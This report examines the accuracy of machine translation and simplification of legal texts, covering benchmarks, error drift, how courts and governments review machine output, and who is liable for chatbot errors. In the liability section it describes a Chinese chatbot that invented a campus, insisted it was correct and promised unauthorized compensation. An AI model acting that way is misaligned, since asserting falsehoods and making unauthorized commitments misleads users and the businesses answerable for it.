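General and specialized systems differed little in tests of English-to-Hindi legal translation. *Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems* (Singh, Kumar and Ekbal, 2025) used 5,000 sentences from legal documents. Two bilingual language experts rated the 20 systems with the highest BLEU scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 84.7 out of 100, then Claude 4 at 82.0. ONLINE-B, which the study groups with the more traditional systems, scored 81.7, and TowerPlus-9B, a small translation model, scored 81.3. The lowest of the 20 scored 76.7.

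These scores combine accuracy with fluency, so a natural-sounding sentence could still score well even if it changed a legal duty. Singh and colleagues also report that quality fell for sentences of 36 to 54 words, although they give no separate scores by length. Legal texts tend to put their conditions and exceptions in long sentences.

Results are less encouraging for languages with little digital text. In the Swiss study, every model did worse when translating into Romansh, which fewer than 50,000 people speak. *Towards English* (2026) tested a version of the translation model NLLB with extra training for legal translation into Mizo. In 230 passages containing legal terms, the model matched the professional translator's choice 65.2% of the time. Its most common mistake was to leave a term in English where the translator had used a Mizo one. In five passages it used a Mizo word that changed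 the legal meaning. For example, it translated "accused" as "troublemaker", which suggests guilt before any court has decided the case.

According to *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026), a 2022 evaluation by Stefaniak found that the handling of legal terms by eTranslation, the European Commission's machine translation service, varied greatly with the languages, the kind of legal text and the term itself. A publisher that has tested a system on French regulations therefore can't assume that it will work equally well on Finnish contracts, even though French and Finnish are both official EU languages.

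### Can reasoning fix the terminology?

Models that reason before answering are better at choosing between two meanings of a legal term. The Italian *procedura concorsuale*, for example, can mean insolvency proceedings or a competitive examination for a public job. Di Natale and colleagues tested models on 250 sentences containing such terms. The prompt listed the possible German translations, and the model had to use the sentence to choose the correct one.

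| Model | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.8% | 78.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 73.6% | 61.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 85.6% | 86.8% |

Longer reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 Plus a great deal, but GPT-5.1 only a little. Short reasoning made Qwen3 Plus worse. GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning feature, got only 64.8% right.

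Even in the best result, 32 of the 250 terms were wrong, although the prompt contained the correct answer. The test also checked only whether the correct term appeared in the translation, so the lease sentence that named one party correctly and the other incorrectly would have passed.

Translators can supplement reasoning with bistro, South Tyrol's public terminology database, which covers about 14,000 Italian legal concepts and often also lists the equivalents used in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Giving a model the right entry would address its tendency to treat legal German as one language. The translator would still have to check that the model used the term consistently.

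### What readers gain and lose from simplification

Simplified versions written by models can help people understand the law. In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2023) used an AI assistant to write simple summaries of court opinions. Non-experts found these easier to understand than existing expert summaries, and in a survey experiment they helped people understand the key features of a ruling. The later Google study of texts simplified by Gemini found only a small benefit for law.

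People who know the key features of a ruling may still not know how it applies to a particular case. Ash (2025), in *Complexity, Simplification, and Court Approval*, registered two further experiments that randomly assign people summaries in legal or plain language. The main measure in one is how well people answer bar exam questions. This is a harder test because such questions often depend on a condition or exception that a short summary might omit.

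*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* measured the readability and errors of models' explanations of 60 articles from Vietnam's penal code, civil code and land law, chosen for their complexity. Each model had to explain each article simply and give a practical example. Law students rated the explanations for accuracy and listed the errors, while 253 people without legal expertise rated readability. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and the table leaves out some less common errors.

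| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating | 3.78 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.39 |
| Readability rating | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.41 | 4.93 |
| All errors in 120 explanations | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |
| Lost exceptions | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Lost core conditions, rights or duties | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Oversimplified rules | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Misinterpreted legal terms | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
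| Invented content | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Examples with the wrong legal result | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy rating but also made the most errors, about 1.6 per explanation. The study suggests that the model explained the simpler parts of an article well and erred on the hardest. An overall rating mostly reflects the simpler parts, so it is less useful to a reader with an unusual case, who needs the harder ones.

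Readability ratings didn't reveal these errors either. The public rated Claude 3 Opus second most readable, even though its explanations contained the most mistakes. GPT-4o was also rated fairly readable, but its most common error was reducing a rule with several conditions to a misleadingly simple one. Someone who reads only the explanation can judge whether it is clear but usually can't tell whether a condition is missing.

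Asking for an example made the task riskier, because the model had to apply the law as well as restate it. The most common error was an example that reached the wrong legal result (110 of 594 errors), and another 57 examples didn't match the provision. Leaving out the examples would have avoided more than a quarter of the errors. But examples help people understand the law, so a publisher might prefer to have a lawyer write or check them.

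These four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers gave them no sample answers to imitate. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the study can't show how many fewer. Researchers repeating such tests with newer models have more material, such as the more than 6,000 pairs of original and simplified legal passages that Rabbani, Roy and colleagues compiled in *Decode the Law*.

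### What happens when models restate a restatement?

A restatement can become the source for another. A law firm might have a model translate a foreign judgment, summarize the translation for a newsletter, and turn the newsletter into a social media post. If the translation omits an exception, the later versions probably will too, because the model writes them without the original judgment.

In the Swiss study, models scored lower when translating from English than from German, French or Italian. The English texts are themselves convenience translations, and lawyers on the team said they were sometimes less precise. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect meaning already lost in the English texts.

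*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how short English texts change when models translate them into another language and back 100 times. The texts were news articles, book summaries and film scripts rather than laws, but one news article was about a fine. The table shows how the article changed when Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, repeatedly translated it into Thai and back.

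| Round | Who the money concerns | What the text reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A lorry driver | A fine, after his load wrote off a car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | A lorry driver | A fine, after a slab damaged a car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus | A fine of $50,000 |
| 50 | A bus | Compensation of $50,000 |
| 100 | A small car | Compensation of $50,000 |

The repeated rounds introduced changes that would each alter the outcome of a case. By the tenth round, the value of the damaged car had become the amount of the fine, and pounds had become dollars. By the fiftieth, the party that had to pay was receiving money.

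To measure such losses, Mohamed and colleagues divided each text into individual facts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost facts about 4.5 times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. Mistral-7B, another small model, lost them faster in both languages. Alternating between the two models didn't help in French, and in Thai it preserved facts better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. Stricter instructions and less random word choice reduced the losses but didn't prevent them.

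*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models rephrased texts repeatedly, some kept changing and others settled into a short cycle of versions. Translations from English to French and back often stabilized early. But a stable text can still be inaccurate, because an insurance clause that loses its illness exception in the first round can stay the same for the next 99. A publisher therefore can't check a translation just by translating it back and forth until it stops changing.

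Much stronger models also damage documents over repeated edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 professional fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation. Three of the best models in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. Giving the models software tools did not reduce the damage, which was worse in longer documents. These were editing tasks rather than restatements of law, so the 25% is not an estimate for legal texts.

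The errors were few but severe, so someone who compared each version only with the one before might have found nothing wrong in many of the comparisons. If the damage had instead built up evenly, each interaction would have corrupted only about 1.4% of the remaining intact content (0.986^20 ≈ 0.75), a change the same reader could easily overlook.

Making every restatement directly from the authoritative text is safer. The law firm can give the model the original judgment each time it wants a summary or a post, and check the result against the judgment rather than the newsletter. If nobody at the firm reads the judgment's language, someone who does should check the first translation, since every later version depends on it.

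## How do courts and governments check machine restatements?

Courts and governments that use machine translation usually have a person check the result, but some checks are much more thorough than others. A lawyer may compare every sentence with the original, or an employee may glance at a translated email before sending it.

| Where | What the machine does | Who checks | What the result is for |
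|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Suggests wording to translators | Lawyer-linguists | Judgments, including binding versions |
| Canada's Federal Court | Assists translators | Language specialists, then a quality control system | Translations of the court's decisions |
| Quebec Superior Court pilot | Translates passages for judges | The judge | Preparatory work |
| Canadian government, routine internal texts | Translates the whole text | The employee, if anyone | Emails, invitations and minutes |
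| Canadian government, high-impact texts | Drafts the translation | A professional translator | Public texts and texts for ministers |

### Courts that translate their own judgments

Lawyer-linguists at the EU's Court of Justice work in Trados Studio, an editor that displays the original and the translation side by side. They receive suggestions from two machine translation systems, the EU's own eTranslation and the commercial DeepL Pro. They can also look up terms in IATE, the EU institutions' shared terminology database, and reuse earlier translations stored in Euramis. The Court calls machine translation indispensable but says it needs careful monitoring, especially for texts with legal effects.

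The monitoring matters more here than for a convenience translation, because the version in the language of the case prevails over the judges' French draft. If a lawyer-linguist accepts a wrong suggestion in that version, the mistake becomes part of the binding judgment.

The court also has to work quickly. *Artificial Intelligence in Legal Translation at the Court of Justice* (Wright, 2025) describes a translation service with a growing workload and a restricted budget. Wright thinks AI could give people faster access to EU case law in their own languages, but thinks its proper role depends on what each translation is for, how the service produces it and what happens to the staff.

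The Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Canada. In December 2023 the court planned a trial of AI for translating its decisions, and by September 2025 its language specialists were using AI tools. The Courts Administration Service, which is responsible for the translations, has a quality control system to ensure they reflect the original reasons and outcome. Neither court's account gives the number of errors its checks find or miss, so outsiders can't judge from these accounts how well the checks work.

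### The Quebec pilot

In a Superior Court of Québec pilot from December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges tried nine AI assistants, one of which translated between French and English. The court's published evaluation, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), explains that judges had to verify everything the assistants produced and could not use them for the final drafting of judgments.

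Judges used the translator in 154 sessions, and 89.6% of their voluntary ratings were positive. The project team also tested it on ten texts, and it scored 10 out of 10 for fidelity to meaning on all of them. Its lowest score on any criterion was an 8 for consistent terminology, which the court attributes to the difficulty of matching French and English legal terms.

Inconsistent terminology can change the meaning of a legal text, as when "automobile" becomes "vehicle" halfway through a leaflet. A text that lost points for terminology may therefore not have deserved full marks for fidelity. The translator also had no knowledge base, and so no glossary of approved terms.

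#### What ten texts can prove

If one in ten of the translator's texts contained an error that changed the legal meaning, a sample of ten texts would still have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing no such errors.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is to find the highest error rate that would still produce ten clean texts at least 5% of the time:

> (1 − error rate)^10 = 0.05, so the error rate is about 26%

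If a translator gets ten texts in a row right, a court can rule out that it is usually wrong, but not that it gets a quarter of its texts wrong. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its texts contain an error, the court would need 299 texts in a row without one.

Even this calculation is too favorable, because it assumes that the ten texts were a random sample of what judges translate and that the evaluator noticed every error. But the team wrote its own test material and graded the results internally. The court describes the tests as idealized and the grading as subjective, and it expects that performance on judges' real requests may be lower.

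The results also apply only to the model the team tested. When an update moved the assistants from GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1, their behaviour changed so much that the team had to retest all nine, which delayed the launch by several weeks. A court that tests a machine translator once and relies on the result for years may no longer be using the model it tested.

### GCtranslate spreads through the Canadian government

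Canada's Translation Bureau, the federal government's translation service, used its large collection of bilingual texts to develop GCtranslate, a translation tool for government employees. After a pilot in seven organizations, the government began a wider rollout on 30 April 2026, which it plans to complete by March 2027. By June 2026, employees had used the tool to translate more than 300 million words, or over 800,000 pages, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

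In the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a senior director who worked on the tool, says that employees had grown tired of waiting days or weeks for translations and had turned to free online tools. They now use GCtranslate for everyday texts that they had never sent to the Bureau's professional translators, so the fair comparison is with a free online translator, which may be less secure and covers less Canadian terminology. Toh also says that the team had to deliver too quickly to go through all the usual approval steps.

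#### Which translations need a professional

Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, issued by the Office of the Chief Information Officer in May 2026, makes GCtranslate the default AI tool for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review high-impact translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. For other texts, the notice strongly recommends a review but does not require one.

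The Bureau's own advice depends more on the possible consequences of an error. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* advises readers to involve a professional if a mistake could misinform someone, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, harm a reputation, or violate someone's language rights. Its *GCTranslate presentation* lists acts, regulations and contracts among the texts in which errors could have serious consequences, and describes AI as suitable for informal emails and the minutes of internal meetings.

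The notice and the advice can lead to different decisions. Suppose a manager emails staff about the deadline for filing a grievance. The email is internal and routine, so the notice does not require a professional review. But if the translation gives the wrong deadline, an employee could lose the right to complain. The Bureau's advice works better for legal content because someone following it would flag this email.

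#### The errors reported in November

MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (November 2026) reported a large number of translation errors in GCtranslate's first six months. A large number is unsurprising at this volume, since one error in every 10,000 words, or about 27 pages, would produce 30,000 errors in 300 million words. The total is a poor measure of quality without the number of words checked and the seriousness of the errors.

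The Bureau had warned employees about bad translations before GCtranslate launched. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* describes two examples from the Bureau's slides. A sign at what looks like a security checkpoint told English speakers to put their keys and phones "in a bin" and French speakers to put them in the garbage (*poubelle*). A road sign telling cyclists to ride in single file used the French word for a computer file or a set of documents (*fichier*).

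These errors came from other tools or careless use of a dictionary. Any French speaker would also notice them, but a translation that changed "within 30 days of discovering the theft" to "within 30 days of the theft" would look normal.

#### Fewer people to review the drafts

The Translation Bureau plans to shrink while GCtranslate spreads. According to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026), the bureau's business plan for 2025 to 2030 would reduce its staff by 339 over five years by not replacing people who retire or resign. The cuts include managers and administrators as well as translators, and a government spokesperson said the final number could change with demand. The plan cites an overall drop in demand for traditional translation as departments turn to free online tools or buy their own AI tools.

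The amount of text that needs review may not fall along with demand for translation. Employees can now produce far more French than before, and under the May notice a professional has to check whatever they produce for the public. The announced figures don't show how much of that text reaches the remaining translators, so we can't tell from them whether the translators can keep up.

The employees' union objects that French speakers will suffer most, because more than 90% of federal translations are from English to French. Informal checking is also limited, because an English-speaking employee who needs GCtranslate to write in French may not read French well enough to notice an error.

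GCtranslate might also help French speakers. Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants* reports that the department responsible for the tool noticed more translation from French to English after introducing it. That could mean more employees are writing in French and letting the tool translate.

### What each safeguard catches

A publisher can combine several safeguards, and it helps to know which errors each is likely to miss. Most of the examples in the table come from texts discussed earlier.

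| Safeguard | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Locked glossary | "Automobile" replaced by "vehicle" | "Must" replaced by "may" |
| Original and restatement side by side | A missing sentence | A mistake already in the original |
| Links to the clause restated | A lost exception in the same clause, if the reader follows the link | An exception in another clause |
| Automatic flagging | A changed amount | A deadline that starts on the wrong day |
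| Full human review | Most kinds of drift | Errors that read naturally |
| Correction notice | Errors that someone reports | Harm that has already happened |

#### Locked glossaries

A locked glossary makes the program use one approved translation for each defined term, which general translation tools don't do by themselves. The Translation Bureau's *Using new language technologies and machine translation* warns that such tools ignore terminology preferences and can't resolve inconsistencies in the source text.

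A glossary can also spread a mistake. If someone had compiled one from the Dutch version of the EU directive on calves, every Dutch leaflet based on it would have used "chain" until 2015. The correct term may depend on the reader's legal system. A glossary that always translates "hypothèque" as "mortgage" would suit readers in Toronto but not in Montreal, so each entry needs to state where it applies.

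#### Side-by-side display

Lawyer-linguists use Trados Studio to see each sentence next to its original, which makes it easier to spot a missing sentence or a wrong figure. This layout is less helpful for finding inconsistencies that span several sentences, such as a lease that calls one party a lessee and the other a landlord. Summaries are harder to display this way because one sentence may condense three clauses from different pages.

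Reviewers also have to consider that the original can be wrong. Polish translators of EU regulations copied mistakes from the English, and a reviewer checking only that the two versions matched would have approved them.

#### Links to the original clause

A link lets readers of a leaflet check the binding text if they understand its language. The link works best when it leads to the exact clause, since few people will search a whole policy for one exception.

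But an accurate quotation or link can still leave the reader with only part of the law. Four of the assistants in the Quebec pilot found and quoted articles from legislation, and a fifth quoted a family law guide written for judges. In the court's tests, all five quoted the expected passage word for word every time. Their answers were complete much less often:

| Assistant | Quoted the expected text exactly | Gave a complete answer |
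|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy Act | 100% | 80% |
| Civil Code | 100% | 70% |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 100% | 70% |
| Criminal Code | 100% | 50% |
| Family law guide | 100% | 40% |

Each percentage comes from only ten questions, so the ranking is uncertain, but the gap between the two columns is large. To find omissions, a publisher can have an editor link every sentence of the leaflet to a clause, then list the clauses that have no link. The editor then decides whether leaving each of them out could change the outcome for a reader.

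#### Automatic flagging

Besides comparing numbers, dates and names, a simple program can flag a restatement that uses words such as "must", "unless" and "except" less often than the original. For the theft leaflet, it would flag the missing "unless", which would lead the editor to the missing illness exception. It would probably not detect that the 30 days now ran from the theft, because the number 30 appears in both texts.

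Like similarity scores, flags are safer for deciding what to read first than for deciding what to skip.

#### Full human review

A qualified reviewer who compares the whole restatement with the original can in principle catch any of these errors, but doing so takes time. India's Allahabad High Court, for example, has 100,000 judgments in Hindi. If each took an hour to check, a reviewer working 1,800 hours a year would need more than 55 years to check them all.

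### How many errors do reviewers miss?

Reviewers certainly miss some errors in machine drafts, but there is little evidence of how many they miss in legal texts. A fluent sentence with the wrong condition lacks the clumsy wording that would alert reviewers to a possible error.

The closest evidence comes from journalism. Poirier and Roy studied articles from La Presse Canadienne, the French-language counterpart of The Canadian Press, where journalists correct machine translations of English stories. They concluded that human correction was indispensable but fallible. This result doesn't apply directly to courts, because a news editor has less time and less reason than a lawyer-linguist to check every qualifier.

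Poirier and Roy (2022) noted in a presentation that earlier studies consistently found correcting machine drafts faster than translating from scratch, but judged quality only by the correctness of the language or by a general impression. Neither measure would reveal that a well-written sentence had lost an exception. They also cited a finding that working from a machine draft improved the translations of weak students and worsened those of strong ones. If this also holds for professionals, machine drafts could worsen the work of the skilled translators a court would choose as reviewers.

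The Quebec pilot's rules required judges to verify everything, but only nine of the 19 respondents to its final survey agreed that the assistants' answers needed significant verification before use. Four disagreed and six were neutral, though some of these ten may have meant that checking was necessary but quick. Several participants worried that relying on the tools could make them less vigilant.

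The court documented fewer than ten cases of invented or inaccurate information in 893 sessions and its own tests, and calls the problem marginal. But that count includes only the cases that someone noticed. In one test, the citation-formatting assistant invented an author's first name. Judges still gave that assistant one of the highest satisfaction ratings, 90.9%, and the court suggests that judges may not notice such rare mistakes.

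#### Measuring the misses

A publisher can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose an insurer adds 20 altered clauses to a batch of leaflets, with changes such as "may" for "must" or a deleted exception, and the reviewer catches 15 of them, or 75%. If the reviewer also finds 30 genuine errors, the batch probably contained about 40 (30 / 0.75), of which about ten remain. The insurer must remove all the planted errors before publication.

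If the planted errors are more obvious than the genuine ones, the estimate will overstate the reviewer's reliability. The planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes the same system has made before.

Another method uses two reviewers who work separately. If the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 of these are the same, the second reviewer has caught 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. Assuming that the second reviewer caught 60% of all the errors, there were 25 in total:

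> estimated errors = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together the reviewers found 23 different errors, so about two remain. This estimate tends to be too low because both reviewers will miss errors that are hard for anyone to spot. It also requires the reviewers to work independently, since a second reviewer who sees the first one's corrections may assume that the rest of the text is fine.

### Correcting errors after publication

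Reviewers will always miss some errors, so a publisher needs to give readers a way to report them, as New Zealand's Rewrite Advisory Panel did for taxpayers. The publisher also needs to act on errors faster than the EU did with its Dutch text on tethering calves.

A correction needs to cover every copy of the wrong wording, not only the published text. At the Court of Justice, finished translations go into Euramis, where other translators can reuse them, so an error fixed in a judgment but not in Euramis could return in a later translation. Errors could also persist through glossaries, summaries made from the faulty version, and the texts used to retrain GCtranslate, which the government plans to retrain periodically.

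The publisher should also keep a dated record of each version so that people can show what the text said when they relied on it. If the publisher knows who received the faulty version, it can contact them. An employee who read the wrong grievance deadline in an email is unlikely to check a website for corrections, so the manager needs to email the correction to the same people.

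## Who is liable when a restatement is wrong?

A correction helps later readers, but someone who has already acted on the wrong wording may want compensation. Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a customer they have 60 days to report a theft, when the policy allows 30. The customer reports it on day 45, and the insurer refuses the $10,000 claim. The refusal is correct under the contract because the policy is the binding text. The customer usually needs a separate legal reason to make someone pay for the chatbot's mistake.

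Courts have decided few cases on who is liable for a language model's errors, and most of those concern fares, qualifications or reputations rather than statutes. They still give a fair idea of how judges would treat a wrong restatement of law.

### The publisher: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. According to the airline's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but Air Canada refused.

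Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. The tribunal treated the complaint as *negligent misrepresentation*, which makes someone liable for a careless statement that another person reasonably relied on. That claim has five elements.

| Element | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | Air Canada owed one because Moffatt was its customer |
| Untrue or misleading statement | The chatbot contradicted the policy page, and an Air Canada employee had admitted its words were misleading |
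| Negligence | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another |
| Resulting loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

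The airline also relied on its tariff but never submitted the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted contract term could have protected the airline.

Damages are meant to put the claimant where they would have been without the misrepresentation. The tribunal said Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare. It awarded the difference of C$650.88, which was in effect the discount that the chatbot had described, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02.

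The decision also contains two C$10 errors. The ticket prices it lists add up to C$1,640.36 and the reduced fares to C$969.48, so the damages should have been C$670.88. But the order is the authoritative text, and a summary that silently corrected the amount would misstate what Air Canada had to pay.

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling low-level and its analysis of the problem superficial. The finding of negligence is especially weak because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. A company with records of careful testing might have a better defence.

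The insurance customer who received the 60-day answer could make much the same argument as Moffatt, but for a loss of $10,000. A customer who never files because of an overly strict leaflet is worse off, since they may never learn they had a valid claim.

### German rulings on chatbots and search summaries

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm took a similar view in May 2026. Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. When someone asked whether the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes, although neither had completed specialist training.

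Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its contractor had trained it only on the company's own texts, which were correct. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the court considered the chatbot a technical means the company used to communicate with customers. Aesthetify had also shown that it could control the answers, because it quickly stopped the error after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter. An insurer therefore can't assume that giving a model the correct policy will excuse a wrong answer.

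The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. It did not award damages to any customer. It did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two decisions may be part of a trend towards holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for their chatbots. Strict liability goes further than *Moffatt*, which required negligence. An order to stop is easier to obtain than compensation.

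Responsibility is less clear when a search engine summarizes other people's pages. In LG München I (2026), two publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, linked them to subscription traps and dubious business practices. The summaries had confused them with unrelated firms. The Munich regional court issued an interim order against Google. It reasoned that the summary was a new statement by Google rather than a search result, and that Google could have compared it with its source pages.

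The court added that the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, because the owners had never made the accusation. Someone harmed by a summary that drops an exception from a correctly worded statute would likewise be unable to sue the statute's publisher, who made no mistake.

Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal the Munich judgment. Four days after that judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other websites, so it did not treat them as the search engine's own commercial statements.

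Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes the Munich ruling as converging with decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different statutes. The Berlin decision suggests this convergence is incomplete. None of the Hamm, Munich and Berlin rulings settles whether a reader who lost money by trusting a summary could recover it.

### The professional who relies on a restatement

Lawyers remain responsible for documents they submit, even if a machine translated them. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a UK immigration tribunal's decision of 5 October 2026. A witness known as YR had written a letter supporting another man's claim for protection. YR first told the judge that his daughter had translated it, but the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", which read like a chatbot's closing question.

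When the judge asked about this, YR said that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge found it unfortunate that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had noticed this. Because a person had been involved, nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight for being machine translated.

The judge criticized the solicitors but did not find them negligent or decide what kind of check would have been enough. Reading the English letter once would have revealed the stray sentence, but finding a wrong date or a missing "not" would have required someone who read Arabic to compare the versions.

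A client who loses money through such an error may be able to sue the lawyer. Under English law, professionals must use reasonable care and skill. If a solicitor missed a deadline in a foreign lease because of an unchecked machine translation, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful solicitor would have had the translation checked, even though the software made the error.

Human translators generally owe their clients reasonable care. They do not guarantee a perfect translation, but a client can sue a careless translator, though the contract may validly limit the translator's liability. Many translators carry professional indemnity insurance, which can pay a successful claim. A reader who is not the client usually has no contract with the translator, and so has to show that the translator took on responsibility towards them too.

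A translator who edits a machine draft is still responsible for the finished text. If a law firm replaces the translator with a free chatbot, nobody has promised the firm a careful translation, and the chatbot's terms of use will probably disclaim accuracy. The firm saves the translator's fee but gives up a possible claim against an insured professional.

### The model's developer

Developers of general-purpose chatbots have had more success in court than companies whose chatbots answer questions about their own business. *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, arose after a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint from a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025).

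Walters sued for defamation and lost. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists three grounds for the ruling, including that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and found within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

Unlike Riehl, someone with no legal training who asks for a summary of their lease may have no other information about the lease. The ruling also concerned the reputation of the person described, not a reader's financial loss.

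In China, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions. It described a campus that did not exist, maintained that the information was correct, and promised Liang 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the case in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the developer had not authorized the promise and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it. The court classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault, but the developer had used common methods to improve accuracy and displayed clear warnings. Sixth Tone reports that users must also prove that the error caused actual harm.

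The contrast with *Moffatt* makes sense because Air Canada wrote its fare policy and could check its chatbot's answers against it. The developer of a general chatbot can't compare every answer with every airline's policy, although it can warn users and make the system more reliable.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But as the law firm DLA Piper points out, defendants can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. The firm had found no American decision like *Moffatt* by June 2026.

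#### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has extended its rules on defective products to software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* says claimants no longer need to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused harm.

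The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) says that AI systems are products even when people use them over the internet, and that their developers count as manufacturers. But the directive may not help someone misled by a machine translation, because it covers only certain losses. *Pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data, does not by itself create liability. The table applies these limits to some invented examples.

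| Loss after a faulty restatement | Type of loss covered? |
|---|---|
| An insurer refuses a theft claim because the customer wrote too late | No, purely financial |
| A trader pays a fine after following a mistranslated customs rule | No, purely financial |
| A resident is injured after following a safety rule with the wrong limit | Yes, personal injury |
| The same mistake damages the resident's home | Yes, damage to property |
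| The same mistake damages a machine used only for business | No, professional property |

The directive will rarely help people who are misled about the law, because most of them lose money, a benefit or a right. In the theft example, the burglar took the customer's property, and the chatbot's mistake cost the customer only the insurance payment.

Even an injured reader might have difficulty claiming under the directive. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so the directive should not apply to the content of e-books or media files. A developer could argue that a mistranslated safety rule is also information, and the reader could reply that the defective product is the system that produced the translation. The preamble's examples are files with fixed content, so they do not clearly settle how courts should treat text that a system generates on request.

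The directive does not affect other legal claims, including those under national contract law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants must rely on ordinary national rules of proof. Some countries make it hard to recover purely financial losses outside a contract.

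### The state

Governments restate their own laws more than almost anyone else, but people usually can't hold them to informal advice that is wrong. The IRS, the US tax agency, has an online Interactive Tax Assistant that answers tax questions based on the details people enter about their situation. Cauble (2026) describes another tool, the EITC Assistant, which shows people whether they qualify for a tax credit for low-income workers and roughly how much they would get.

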